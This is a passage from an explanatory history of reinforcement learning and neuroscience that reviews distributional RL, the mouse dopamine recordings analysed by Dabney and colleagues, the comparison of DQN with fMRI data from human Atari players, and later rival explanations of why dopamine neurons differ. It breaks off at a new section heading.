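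These scores are the best that each agent reached at any point in training, so they make every agent look better than it typically was. In a harder setting, where the game ignored the agent's chosen action a quarter of the time, C51 still improved on DQN by a median of 21.5%, on a scale that runs from random play to DQN. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019), many later distributional methods, including quantile regression, did better than C51.

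It isn't obvious why learning the distribution should help, because C51 still picks the action with the highest mean and ignores the rest of the distribution. Bellemare and his co-authors called the gain surprising and suggested several causes. In *Space Invaders*, for example, they found a moment when three actions would make the agent fire too early and lose. The predicted distributions for those actions put substantial probability on a return of zero, while those for the safe actions put little there. An average would have merged losing and surviving into a number that matched neither, which is a poor target for a network to learn.

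Another possible cause was that the error measure used to train C51 is easy for a network to minimise. Results in *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) suggest that this can't be the whole explanation.

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that predicting a distribution makes a network learn better internal representations. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, the paper that also contains the mouse analysis. They trained an ordinary and a distributional agent on *Ms. Pac-Man*, froze both, and trained a separate, simple decoder to redraw the screen from the 512 numbers in each agent's last hidden layer. The redrawn screens were considerably more accurate for the distributional agent. The two networks had the same architecture up to that layer,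 so the difference came from training, not extra capacity.

Dabney and colleagues isolated the effect in a small experiment with pictures. A network saw either a photograph of a dog, followed by a reward of −1 or +3 at even odds, or a photograph of a bird, always followed by +1. Both rewards average +1, so a network that learns only the average doesn't need to tell dogs from birds, but a distributional network does because the spreads differ. When the dog's reward was then changed to always be +3, the distributional network adapted much faster. In a control experiment, they replaced the dogs and birds with ships and aeroplanes at the same time as the reward changed, and most of the advantage disappeared. This shows that the advantage came mostly from features the network had already learned, not from generally faster learning.

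So two agents that learn the same average rewards can represent the world differently because they were trained by different rules. If the brain uses a distributional rule, its effect on representations might be one of the benefits. The mouse recordings, however, are evidence only about the rule, not about that effect.

### Optimistic and pessimistic channels

C51 has no obvious counterpart in the brain, since nobody has found neurons that list probabilities for 51 fixed totals. The quantile version and its relatives are more plausible because they need only a small change to temporal-difference learning. The system keeps many predictions, each with its own error. Each pair forms a channel, and each channel has two learning rates:

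V(new) = V(old) + a⁺·d if the error d is positive

V(new) = V(old) + a⁻·d if the error d is negative

The important quantity is the share of the weight that falls on positive errors, s = a⁺/(a⁺ + a⁻), which is always 0.5 in the original rule.

On the machine that pays 0 or 10 at even odds, a payout of 10 gives an error of 10 − V and a payout of 0 gives an error of −V. The prediction V stops drifting when the upward and downward pushes cancel out on average. This happens when a⁺·(10 − V) = a⁻·V, which gives V = 10·s. The table shows three channels.

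| Share of positive weight, s | a⁺ | a⁻ | Prediction settles at | Change after a payout of 10 | Change after a payout of 0 | Error if the machine pays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 2 | +0.16 | −0.16 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 8 | +0.16 | −0.16 | −4 |

An unusual payout of 4 is more than the first channel predicted and less than the other two predicted, so a single reward produces errors of +2, −1 and −4. The prediction each channel settles on is also its reversal point, the reward size at which its error changes sign. If the machine always paid 5, all three channels would settle at 5. The spread of the predictions therefore reflects the spread of the rewards.

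Researchers call the high channels optimistic and the low ones pessimistic. An optimistic channel predicts one of the better outcomes that can occur, never more than the best.

In the strict quantile version, a positive error raises the prediction by a fixed step, however large the error is, and a negative error lowers it by another fixed step. If the upward step is 3 and the downward step is 1, the prediction settles at the 75th percentile, where payouts below it are three times as common as payouts above it. On the machine that pays 0 or 10, a channel with s = 0.2 would fall to 0 and one with s = 0.8 would rise to 10, while the middle channel could settle anywhere between. The rule in the table instead yields expectiles, which generalise the average as quantiles generalise the median.

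Dabney and colleagues combined the two rules in their Atari agent, which had 200 channels, each with a different share. Errors up to 1 counted in proportion to their size, and all larger errors counted equally. For neurons they preferred the proportional rule, since it would be odd for a cell to fire at only two rates, and the recorded responses were close to straight lines on either side of the reversal point. The brain theory is therefore similar to the successful agents but not identical to any of them.

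When the reward is several steps ahead, each channel must also compare its prediction with one drawn at random from all the channels' predictions for the next moment. "A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning" suggests that sparse, loosely organised connections could do this in the brain. The paper's main test didn't depend on this comparison because it used responses to the reward itself.

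### What the mouse neurons did

The recordings came from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. Eshel, Tian and colleagues (2016) had already analysed them in *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Uchida co-wrote both papers.

The mice were thirsty, and their heads were held still while electrodes recorded from the ventral tegmental area. Their dopamine neurons carried a light-sensitive protein, so the experimenters could identify these neurons by whether they fired in response to a flash of blue light. Each of the two tasks used five mice, which didn't have to do anything to earn water.

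In the first task, the mouse received a drop of water in one of seven sizes: 0.1, 0.3, 1.2, 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 microlitres. In half of the rewarded trials, an odour signalled that water was coming but not how much. The experimenters set how often each size appeared so that the average drop was about 5 microlitres. They recorded from 40 identified dopamine neurons.

Some of the 40 cells reversed between the two smallest drops and others between the two largest, whereas a single average prediction would give them all about the same reversal point. To check that this spread wasn't noise, Dabney and colleagues split each cell's trials at random into two halves and estimated the reversal point from each. The two estimates correlated at R = 0.58, averaged over 1,000 splits. With a drop of 5 microlitres, 13 of the 40 cells fired significantly above their resting rate and 10 significantly below it.

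The second task varied the probability. One odour signalled a 10% chance of water, another a 50% chance and a third a 90% chance, and the drop was always 3.75 microlitres. Here the researchers looked at the response to the odour, which should grow with the reward that a cell's channel predicts. They measured where each cell's response to the 50% odour fell between its other two responses:

position = (response to 50% − response to 10%) / (response to 90% − response to 10%)

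A cell that adds 1 spike per second for the 10% odour, 4 for the 50% odour and 5 for the 90% odour has a position of 0.75, so it responds to even odds as if reward were likely. Under the standard theory, every cell should have the same position, though it needn't be 0.5, because the mice might dislike or enjoy risk in general. Dabney and his co-authors therefore compared each cell with the average of all the cells. Of 31 cells, 10 were significantly optimistic and 9 significantly pessimistic. The researchers estimated that chance would produce about 3 such cells.

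The experimenters recorded most of these neurons one at a time, on different days, so a cell could have looked optimistic only because the mouse expected more water that day. Two findings count against this explanation. The mice licked the spout in anticipation, but sessions with more licking for the 50% odour did not have more optimistic cells. The experimenters also once recorded four dopamine neurons simultaneously in one mouse, and those four differed reliably in their responses to the 50% odour.

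The theory also requires other cells to hold the varied predictions. In the ventral tegmental area, neurons that release the inhibitory transmitter GABA probably supply the prediction that dopamine neurons subtract from the reward. In the mouse with the most GABA cells recorded, 12 of 36 were optimistic and 11 were pessimistic. The researchers identified these cells by their firing patterns rather than with light, so their identity is less certain.

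### The link between asymmetry and reversal point

Different reversal points alone are weak evidence for the theory, since neurons could differ for many reasons. The theory also predicts that a dopamine neuron with a high reversal point will respond steeply to rewards above that point and weakly to rewards below it, because an optimistic channel settles high by giving positive errors more weight.

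Dabney and colleagues fitted one straight line to each cell's responses above its reversal point and another to those below, and used the two slopes as estimates of a⁺ and a⁻. The positive share s averaged 0.48 across cells, close to the 0.5 of the original rule, but it varied from cell to cell, and cells with a higher share had higher reversal points (P = 0.00008). To avoid a built-in correlation, they took the slopes from one half of the trials and the reversal points from the other. They excluded one cell because no drop size raised its firing, so it had no upper slope.

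Allowing each cell its own asymmetry in slope reduced the error in predicting its firing on a left-out trial by only 3.4%. Dabney and colleagues argue that this still matters, because in their simulations an improvement of that size corresponded to a difference of about 50% in how well the reward distribution could be recovered. But the simulations assumed that noise is independent from cell to cell, and Eshel and colleagues had found that dopamine neurons recorded together fluctuate strongly together, so the 50% figure is less certain than the 3.4%.

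The most ambitious test ran the slot-machine example backwards. If channels with shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have settled at 2, 5 and 8, one can look for a set of rewards that would have put them there. It must satisfy, for every channel:

s × (average amount by which rewards exceed V) = (1 − s) × (average amount by which rewards fall short of V)

A payout of 0 or 10 at even odds satisfies all three. For the channel at 2, the left side is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and the right side is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Dabney and his co-authors used each neuron's reversal point as V and its slope share as s, then searched for the 100 reward amounts that came closest to balancing all the cells at once. The result had several peaks, like the real distribution of drop sizes. Simulated neurons that followed the classical rule did not produce this match, and distorting the measured shares made the real neurons' match much worse.

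This test is less convincing for the probability task. The researchers could not measure slopes there, so they estimated each cell's share from its response to the 50% odour. When the chance of a reward is 50%, the theory makes a channel's prediction proportional to its share, as in V = 10·s above, so this method comes close to assuming the right answer for that odour. The good matches for the 10% and 90% odours are stronger evidence.

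### Alternatives that the authors tested

Dabney and his co-authors also simulated simpler explanations and ran them through the same analysis. Their supplement covers five models in which the brain doesn't learn a distribution in the way they propose:

- **Noise.** All cells signal the same error, plus random variation. The estimates from the two halves of the trials then don't agree with each other.
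- **A constant offset.** Each cell fires a little more or less than the others all the time. The offset disappears when the analysis subtracts the cell's resting rate.
- **An offset plus a ceiling on firing.** To the authors' surprise, this produced apparent differences in reversal point that survived the split-half check. But cells with high reversal points then had low positive shares, the opposite of what the mice showed. The model also had no drop size that reliably raised firing in some cells and lowered it in others.
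- **An offset only at the moment of reward.** This would explain the spread of reversal points, though the authors know of no mechanism for it. It doesn't explain the link with the slopes.
- **Different slopes with a shared prediction.** If the channels pool their errors before learning, their predictions all converge on the same number. Noise and a ceiling on firing can still make the reversal points look different, but again without the link to the slopes.

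The link between slope and reversal point rules out most of these models, but "A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning" identifies a way it could be an artifact. If a neuron's true response curve bends more than the curve used to fit it, the analysis can find a link that doesn't exist. The paper reports two checks. A curved fit beat a straight one in only 6 of 79 tests on the real cells, and the correlation remained at 0.41 when the data were refitted with a strongly bending curve. These are good checks on the models the paper considered, but other researchers have since proposed explanations it did not consider.

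The paper also describes two variants that would still count as distributional learning. In the first, dopamine neurons all respond symmetrically, and the asymmetry lies in the receiving cells, perhaps in their balance of D1 and D2 receptors. This would produce different reversal points with no link to the firing slopes, so it can't be the only mechanism, but it could operate alongside asymmetric firing. In the second, the wiring between prediction cells and dopamine neurons is imprecise. The basic model pairs each dopamine neuron with one prediction cell, which is unrealistic. Simulations showed that rough wiring is enough, as long as each prediction cell connects mostly to the region that its errors come from. If every prediction cell connects evenly to every dopamine neuron, the system learns only a single average.

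### One data set, two readings

Eshel and colleagues had described the same 40 neurons as strikingly uniform. They fitted one curve to the average response of all the cells:

response = F × √reward / (√reward + √σ)

F is the highest firing rate and σ is the drop size that produces half of it. They then scaled this curve by a single number for each neuron. The largest drop added from 2 to almost 30 spikes per second, depending on the neuron, but the scaled curve explained 84% of the variation in the average cell's responses. They concluded that each neuron signals the same error at a different strength, so a cell in the striatum could read the signal from any few dopamine neurons.

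They had also looked for the kind of differences between cells that the distributional theory requires. Adding a threshold, the drop size at which a cell starts to respond, barely improved the fit. For most neurons, a model in which cells differed by a shift along the drop-size axis did worse than one in which they differed by scale.

The two readings of the same recordings differ in large part because of the first 200 milliseconds after the water arrives. Dopamine neurons fire a quick burst then, probably in response to the click of the feeder, and it is above the resting rate for every drop size. Eshel's group counted spikes from 0 to 600 milliseconds, which includes this burst, while Dabney's group counted from 200 to 600 milliseconds. With the burst included, few responses fall below the resting rate, so a reversal point is hard to find. When Dabney and colleagues repeated the earlier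 analysis with both windows, the shared curve explained 80% of the variance in the longer window and only 40% in the shorter one.

Both groups' main results held when they changed the length of their measurement window, but this doesn't settle the disagreement. Eshel's group tried lengths from 300 to 1,000 milliseconds, always starting when the reward arrived. Dabney's group extended their window to 1,000 milliseconds but still started it at 200 milliseconds. Leaving out the first burst is reasonable, since Eshel's group also described it as unrelated to value. But the cells that receive dopamine get that burst along with the rest of the signal, and it isn't known whether they can separate the two.

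Large rewards cause the largest responses, so they dominate explained variance. The shared curve can therefore fit well by that measure while missing the small dips below the resting firing rate, where the distributional theory predicts the clearest differences between neurons. Each of Eshel's models also let neurons differ in only one way. Because the neurons differ so much in response strength, the model that varied scale was bound to fit best, even if the neurons also differ slightly in their reversal points.

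The two conclusions therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. These neurons differ mostly in how strongly they respond, and the 2020 analysis concerns a smaller, additional difference. Dabney and colleagues note that one of the first studies of reward probability had already mentioned apparent variety among dopamine neurons in a footnote.

### How much rests on these cells

The main findings rest on 40 neurons in one task and 31 in the other, from five mice in each task. The mice contributed 3, 6, 9, 16 and 6 neurons in the first task and 1, 4, 16, 1 and 9 in the second. Differences between mice could produce the variety among neurons, so the hardest test for the theory is whether that variety exists within a single brain. Only one mouse in each task had enough neurons for a proper test.

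Cells within each of those two mice did differ in this way. In the drop-size task, a 5-microlitre drop raised firing above the resting rate in 6 of 16 cells and lowered it in 5. In the probability task, the paper reports 4 optimistic and 5 pessimistic cells out of 17, although its methods section lists 16 cells for that mouse. The link between slope and reversal point also held within the one mouse from the drop-size task (P = 0.002), which is encouraging but comes from a single animal.

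The sample is also narrow because all the mice were male and all the electrodes were in one part of the ventral tegmental area. Eshel's group had left out three more light-identified neurons because reward suppressed them, and it is unclear what these cells do. The tasks involved no choices, so the recordings can't show whether a mouse uses the distribution to make decisions. If the striatum averaged all the channels, it would receive much the same information as in the 1997 theory.

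The study adds a finer match in the learning rule. The theorists of the 1990s had seen the puzzling recordings before they explained them, but here the algorithm came first, and researchers used it to decide what to look for in data that another analysis had already found uniform. As with the 1997 theory, the match doesn't extend to what is valued.

Dabney and colleagues listed several testable predictions. A neuron that is optimistic in one task should remain optimistic relative to other neurons in another task, even though its reversal point moves with the size of the rewards. When a reward loses value, optimistic neurons should lower their predictions more slowly than pessimistic ones. Blocking should also depend on the spread of rewards, because individual channels continue to register errors when a reward varies around a well-predicted average. And if experimenters used light to activate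 only the optimistic neurons, the animal should learn a distorted distribution, which might show in its attitude to risk. These were all open questions in 2020, and most of the experiments that address them date from 2024 or later.

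## 2015 to 2021: a game-playing network compared with the brains of human players

The mouse recordings could test only for a match in the learning rule, because a thirsty mouse waiting for water has little to work out about its situation. In a video game, thousands of pixels change many times a second, and the player has to extract a few facts from them, such as where the ball is and which way it is moving. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of people playing Atari games and compared the scans with the internal activity of DQN, the deep Q-network that Bellemare's group had adapted to make C51.

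### From the screen to a value for each action

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented the first version of DQN, a network that learns its own features from the screen images and the score. DeepMind published a larger version in 2015.

The network's input is the last four frames of the game, because one frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Each frame is a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, so the input has 28,224 numbers. In the 2015 version, which Cross's group used, three convolutional layers process these numbers. A convolutional layer applies filters, which are small grids of weights, across the image. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The first layer has 32 filters that cover 8 by 8 pixels each, and the next two have 64 filters each. The later filters work on the maps from the layer before,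 so they can respond to larger and more complex patterns. A fourth layer of 512 units then combines information from the whole screen.

The output layer has one unit for each possible action. Each unit's activity estimates the total discounted reward that would follow if the agent took that action now and then played as well as possible. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but during training it sometimes acts at random so that it keeps trying actions whose value it may have underestimated.

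Nobody gives the network the correct values to copy. The training algorithm makes its own target from the reward and the next screen:

target = r + γ × (highest output for the next screen)

DQN then adjusts its weights to reduce (target − output for the action taken)². The difference inside the brackets is a reward prediction error, with the value of the best next action in place of V(next). DQN has the temporal-difference rule built in, so comparing it with the brain can't provide new evidence that the brain uses that rule.

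Training on each moment as it happens works badly because consecutive frames are nearly identical and the agent's current habits determine what it experiences next. If moving left currently looks best, most of the training examples will come from the left side of the screen, and mistakes can reinforce themselves. Mnih and colleagues therefore kept a replay memory of the most recent million frames, along with the action, reward and next screen for each. Every update used 32 of these experiences, drawn at random. The network could also learn from the same event many times. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance fell severely without replay.

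Because scores vary so much from game to game, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1 during training. This let them use the same settings for all games, but the agent could not distinguish a large reward from a small one.

### Predicting brain activity from the network

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag several seconds behind the activity of neurons. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, which in this study were 2.5 millimetres wide and contained hundreds of thousands of neurons each. No single unit in a network should correspond to a voxel, so researchers use an encoding model, a regression that predicts each voxel's activity from many units at once. Cross and colleagues built theirs in these steps:

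1. They trained a separate DQN on each game, without any data from people.
2. They ran the frames from each person's games through the trained network and recorded the activity of its four hidden layers, the layers between input and output. The network did not control the game, and its weights did not change.
3. They reduced each layer to 100 numbers per moment with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of units that capture most of the variation. Four layers gave 400 numbers.
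4. The scanner made one image of the brain per second, so they averaged the 400 numbers over each second.
5. To allow for the delay in the blood signal, they made two copies, shifted by five and six seconds. What was on the screen at second 100 could then help to predict the signal at seconds 105 and 106. This gave 800 predictors.
6. For every voxel, they fitted 800 weights by ridge regression, which minimises Σ(measured − predicted)² + λ·Σ(weight²). The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Without a penalty, so many weights could fit the noise in the roughly 5,300 seconds that each person spent on a game.
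7. They used the fitted weights to predict the voxel's activity in runs that they had left out of the fitting, and correlated the prediction with the measurement.

To find out what correlations chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the measured signal in 40-second blocks, which preserved its slow drifts, and repeated the comparison 100,000 times.

The researchers fit a separate weighted mixture of the network's features to each voxel. A high correlation means that the mixture rises and falls with the voxel's activity. This can show that the network's layers contain information that the voxel also carries, but not that the brain computes it in the same way.

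### Six players, three games

The study had only six participants, but each played *Pong*, *Enduro* and *Space Invaders* for about an hour and a half per game, or 4.5 hours in total, in 33 runs over four days. In *Enduro*, the player races a car and has to overtake others, and in *Space Invaders* the player shoots at rows of descending aliens. With this much data, the researchers could fit and test the model separately in each person and treat the other five as replications.

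In all three games, the network predicted activity along the dorsal visual pathway, which runs from the visual cortex at the back of the head up into the parietal lobe and helps to guide movement. The predictions also held in the posterior parietal cortex, where this pathway ends, and in the motor and premotor areas that prepare and control movements. They were less accurate in the ventral pathway, which runs down into the temporal lobe and helps to recognise objects. To check the method, the researchers ran the same analysis on two spheres of air in front of one participant's head, and no voxel there passed the test.

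Any model that contains information about the screen will predict the visual cortex to some degree, so much depends on the alternatives. Cross and colleagues compared DQN with four:

- the participant's own movements with the left and right hands;
- the main patterns of variation in the raw pixels, found by principal component analysis;
- a DQN trained on one of the other games;
- a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, with similar layers to DQN but no information about actions or rewards.

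DQN predicted brain activity better than all four alternatives in every participant but one. The autoencoder and the DQN trained on another game came next, and both did better than the pixel patterns. The agreement between participants is better evidence for DQN's advantage than the paper's p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, which comes from a test across many voxels that are not independent of one another.

The comparison with the autoencoder supports the paper's main claim, that the brain organises its description of the game around action and reward and doesn't only compress the image. But the two networks also differed in their training data: the autoencoder trained on recorded frames from one participant, while DQN trained on 25 million steps of its own play. Blurring a ball that covers a few pixels also adds little to an autoencoder's error, whereas a *Pong* player needs to track the ball. The result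 therefore shows that learning to play the game produces more brain-like features than learning to redraw it, but not that reward is the only kind of training that would do so.

Cross and colleagues did not test an untrained DQN, which would have shown how much of the match came from the network's architecture alone. In a later study with 23 players, *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*, Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel (2026) report that the architecture was not enough by itself.

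In a further analysis, the researchers put the DQN layers, the autoencoder and the pixel patterns into one regression to measure the brain activity that each explained and the others did not. Every DQN layer, especially the third and fourth, explained some activity of its own. So did the autoencoder and the pixel patterns, which means that DQN's features leave out some of what these brain areas represent.

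### What the network and the cortex both represent

Studies of object recognition had often found a gradient, in which early layers of a network best predict early visual areas and later layers predict areas further along. DQN showed no clear gradient in *Pong* or *Enduro*, and only a partial one in *Space Invaders*, where the first two layers contributed less to predictions for parietal, motor and frontal areas than for early visual areas. The third and fourth layers were the most useful everywhere, even for the early visual cortex. Cross and colleagues suggest this is because visual signals are already heavily processed when they reach the cortex, while DQN's first layer is still close to the raw pixels. They also note that four layers may be too few for a gradient to appear.

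*Pong* made it possible to find out what the later layers contained, because the positions of the two paddles and the position and velocity of the ball describe the whole game. The researchers labelled these in every frame, then used representational similarity analysis, which measures how different each pair of moments is, first according to one description of the game and then according to another. If the two sets of differences correlate, the two descriptions organise the game in a similar way.

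The raw pixels had a correlation of only 0.058 with the labelled quantities, compared with 0.53 for DQN's third layer and 0.55 for its fourth. Two screens with the ball in different places have almost identical pixels, so the network has to transform the image to make that difference large. In all six participants, activity in visual, parietal and motor areas also correlated with the labelled quantities and with DQN's last two hidden layers.

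The researchers then refitted the encoding model using one third-layer filter at a time. In *Pong*, the filters with more information about the ball and paddles predicted brain activity better. In *Enduro*, a filter that responded to cars and the edges of the road was among the best predictors in every participant, while one that responded to the scoreboard was among the worst in five of the six. The same filters tended to predict brain activity well in different participants. In *Pong* and *Enduro*, though less reliably in *Space Invaders*, the filters that best predicted a person's brain activity also best predicted which way that person would move.

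### Features that ignore the weather

A useful description of a game should leave out what doesn't matter. *Enduro* is a natural test of this because the scene changes from sun to snow, dusk, night and fog while the driving stays much the same. The researchers used mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing doesn't help predict another. It was zero between the weather and the players' left and right moves, but 1.70, close to the maximum of 1.81, between the weather and the largest pattern of variation in the pixels. The weather therefore strongly affected the image but had no bearing on steering. The number of aliens left on the screen played a similar role in *Space Invaders*, with 1.52 for the pixels and 0.07 for the moves.

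The researchers then scored each of the 64 filters in the third layer on how little it reflected the weather, an irrelevant detail. For each brain area, they correlated those scores with how well the filters predicted activity there. A positive correlation means that filters that ignore the weather more tend to predict the area better.

In both games, correlations were lowest in early visual areas and higher in later areas of the dorsal pathway, including the posterior parietal cortex. In *Enduro*, a parietal area ranked first or second in every participant. Cross and colleagues conclude that the brain removes irrelevant detail as information moves towards the parietal cortex.

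The evidence for this is indirect, because it depends on which of DQN's filters predict each area. The scores are also relative to other voxels, so a high score doesn't mean that an area ignores the weather completely. DQN itself isn't a good example of a system that ignores such detail, because most of its filters still carried information about the weather or the number of aliens, and its play suffers when the screen's contrast changes in a way that wasn't in its training.

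### Different scores, similar features

The encoding model assumes that the network and the players solve the same problem, so it matters whether they play alike. The supplement to the paper by Cross and colleagues compares the average scores of the network and the players.

| Game | DQN in this study | DQN of 2015 | Six players, lowest to highest | Expert player | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
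| *Pong* | 17.2 | 18.9 | −3.1 to 1.5 | 9.3 | −20.6 |
| *Enduro* | 348 | 302 | 198 to 230 | 310 | 0 |
| *Space Invaders* | 910 | 1,976 | 664 to 1,399 | 1,652 | 158 |

A score in *Pong* is the player's points minus the opponent's, and the first to 21 wins. The network therefore won by about 21 to 4, while the participants were roughly level with the computer opponent. Runs lasted eight minutes and often ended mid-game, which kept the participants' scores in *Pong* and *Enduro* closer to zero. But a player winning most of the points would still have been well ahead when time ran out, so the gap in *Pong* is probably real, even if it is smaller than the table shows. In *Space Invaders*, the network scored less than half as much as the published DQN, and three of the six participants beat it.

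The difference in practice limits what the comparison can show about learning. The participants practised each game for five minutes before the first scan and then played it for about 90 minutes, while the network trained for 25 million steps. Any similarities between them at the end came from different learning processes. The players presumably already had most of the knowledge they used, such as that a ball bounces.

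A difference in skill is less of a problem for the claim about representation. A weaker player still has to keep track of the ball, and the encoding model needs only the network's features, not its skill. The bigger risk is that the network may have had little practice with the situations human players get into, a concern Cross raises in his doctoral dissertation, *The Neural Mechanisms of Value Construction* (2022). Its features might then describe those situations poorly, which would make the match look weaker than it is. The scores don't explain the pattern of results either. The network's scores were most like the participants' in *Space Invaders*, but that was the game in which it predicted their moves worst.

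To make those predictions, the researchers fitted a classifier to each person's choices between left and right, using the activity of the network's hidden layers. The classifiers were right 84.3% of the time in *Enduro*, 75.0% in *Pong* and 67.9% in *Space Invaders*, where guessing would give 50%. The network's own estimates were also higher for the direction the person chose. These tests covered only the moments when people moved left or right. Across all possible actions, people chose to do nothing more often than DQN did and combined buttons less often, which Cross and colleagues attributed to the physical effort of pressing them.

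### The reward circuit

The paper reports no result for the striatum or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe. Neither is among its 12 regions of interest or the areas it lists as predicted by the network. The study therefore found its match outside the circuit that earlier researchers had linked to reward and value, though this isn't evidence that the network fails to match that circuit. Cross's dissertation describes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex as the main place the brain represents the value of different options on a common scale. In another chapter, where participants valued foods, he and his co-authors found value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex.

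The study did look for one kind of value. The researchers subtracted the network's average output over all actions from its outputs for moving left and right, then searched for brain areas whose activity followed the higher result. They found this signal in the premotor and supplementary motor areas, which help to plan movements, and in the primary visual and motor cortex. It appeared in motor or premotor areas in all six participants for *Enduro*, five for *Pong* and three for *Space Invaders*.

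The subtraction removes most of what a reward circuit would be expected to signal. Suppose the outputs for left, right and staying put are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. The average is 0.5, and left is 0.1 above it. If the player's prospects improve and the outputs rise to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, left is still 0.1 above the average. The signal tracks how much better one move is than the others but misses the general improvement, which produces a dopamine burst in the standard theory. The paper does not report looking for the average itself. It included rewards and losses in the regression only to separate their effects from those of the action values.

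Value and state aren't strictly separate in the cortex. In *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022) trained mice and deep reinforcement learning agents on the same task and found similar signals for the value of a situation in the agents and in the mice's posterior parietal cortex. But this is still a match in representation. To test for a match in the learning rule, researchers would have to calculate the prediction error at each moment and compare it with activity in the striatum or among dopamine neurons, as Daw's group did for the striatum with the two-step task. Cross and colleagues froze their network, so it wasn't learning while it processed the players' screens.

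A match in representation, like a match in the learning rule, shows little about what a system values. A DQN trained to lose at *Pong* would still have to track the ball and paddles to miss, so its features might predict activity in the same brain areas about as well, even though it would value the opposite outcome.

In *Enduro*, once a player has overtaken the required number of cars, flags appear on the scoreboard and the game awards no more points until the next day begins. The participants still had to drive and avoid other cars, but the network's predictions of reward dropped to zero and its outputs no longer indicated what the players were doing. Cross and colleagues fixed this by copying a scoreboard from the middle of a run into every frame of the recordings, so that the flags never appeared in the network's input.

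## 2020 to 2025: other explanations of why dopamine neurons differ

Distributional learning, one explanation of why dopamine neurons differ, had accounted for the differences better than the simpler alternatives that Dabney and colleagues simulated. Between 2021 and 2024, other researchers proposed different mechanisms, mostly as additions to distributional learning. Others questioned whether dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors at all.

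### Stronger responses to rare rewards

In distributional learning, many neurons together represent the distribution of possible rewards, and no single neuron has to reflect its shape. Rothenhoefer, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Rewards Amplify Dopamine Responses*, tested whether single neurons do reflect it. Two monkeys saw a picture and two seconds later received 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 millilitres of juice. After one picture, the three amounts were equally likely. After another, 0.4 millilitres came 11 times out of 15, and the other two amounts came twice each.

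Both pictures predict the same average amount of juice, 0.4, so receiving 0.6 is an error of +0.2 after either one. The monkeys valued the pictures about equally, and their dopamine neurons responded equally to both. But the neurons responded to 0.6 with a larger burst, and to 0.2 with a deeper dip, when those amounts were rare. In 29 of the 40 neurons, the response rose more steeply with the amount of juice after the picture that rarely led to 0.2 or 0.6. The rare amounts weren't novel, because the monkeys received each amount hundreds of times per session.

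The recordings were also consistent with distributional learning in that the neurons' reversal points were more spread out when the three amounts were equally likely. But the stronger responses to rare rewards remained after the researchers corrected for each neuron's reversal point. They concluded that there are two complementary mechanisms, one across the population and one within each neuron.

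Rarity may not be the cause, because the two distributions also differ in spread. The standard deviation is about 0.16 millilitres when the amounts are equally likely and 0.10 when 0.4 dominates, so an error of 0.2 is 1.2 standard deviations in the first case and 1.9 in the second. Neurons that scale their errors to the spread would respond in much the same way as neurons sensitive to rarity. *Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* (Diederen, Spencer and colleagues, 2016) had already found evidence of such scaling in people, whose midbrain and striatal responses to errors were steeper when rewards varied less.

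### Rewards on a curve

The standard rule treats a drop of 20 microlitres as worth twice a drop of 10, but neurons rarely respond in proportion to their input. In many parts of the brain, responses level off as if the cell divided its input by a total that includes the input itself. Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, applied this operation, called divisive normalization, to reward:

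U(R) = Rⁿ / (σⁿ + Rⁿ)

R is the amount of reward, σ is the amount that produces half the maximum response, and n makes the curve S-shaped. Louie set n to 2 in nearly all the simulations. The learning rule is the ordinary one, with a single learning rate, except that U(R) replaces the reward.

An asymmetry still appears when, for example, a mouse expects 10 microlitres and gets 5 more or 5 less. In a cell with σ = 5, U rises by 0.10 for the larger drop and falls by 0.30 for the smaller one. In a cell with σ = 40, it rises by 0.064 and falls by 0.043. The first cell is pessimistic and the second optimistic. On the slot machine that pays 0 or 10 at even odds, their reversal points would be about 4.1 and 7.0.

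Louie suggests that dopamine neurons differ because the connections that carry reward signals to them vary in number or strength. In a simulation of the mouse experiment, such cells reproduced the link between slope and reversal point. The decoding method of the 2020 study also recovered several different reward distributions from the simulated cells. So successful decoding can't show that the brain uses separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. But Louie collected no new recordings, and the simulation made the seven drop sizes equally likely, whereas the real mice received the 5-microlitre drop 31% of the time.

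Louie presents normalization as a way for the brain to achieve distributional learning, but normalization makes a different prediction about single cells. In the 2020 theory, each cell has a fixed balance between positive and negative errors. With normalization, that balance depends on the size of the rewards, so if all rewards became larger, every cell should become more pessimistic but keep its rank among the others. This prediction is weaker if σ adjusts to recent rewards, which Louie also considers likely. The theories also differ in how high a cell's reversal point on the slot machine can be. Under normalization with n = 2, it cannot exceed about 7.1, whatever the value of σ, but a distributional channel's can settle close to 10.

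The model also raises a problem for studies of behaviour. Louie simulated learners who chose between a sure 20 points and an even chance of 0 or 40, then fitted their choices with a standard model that allows separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. The fit gave two different rates, although every simulated learner had only one.

### A code that makes the best use of spikes

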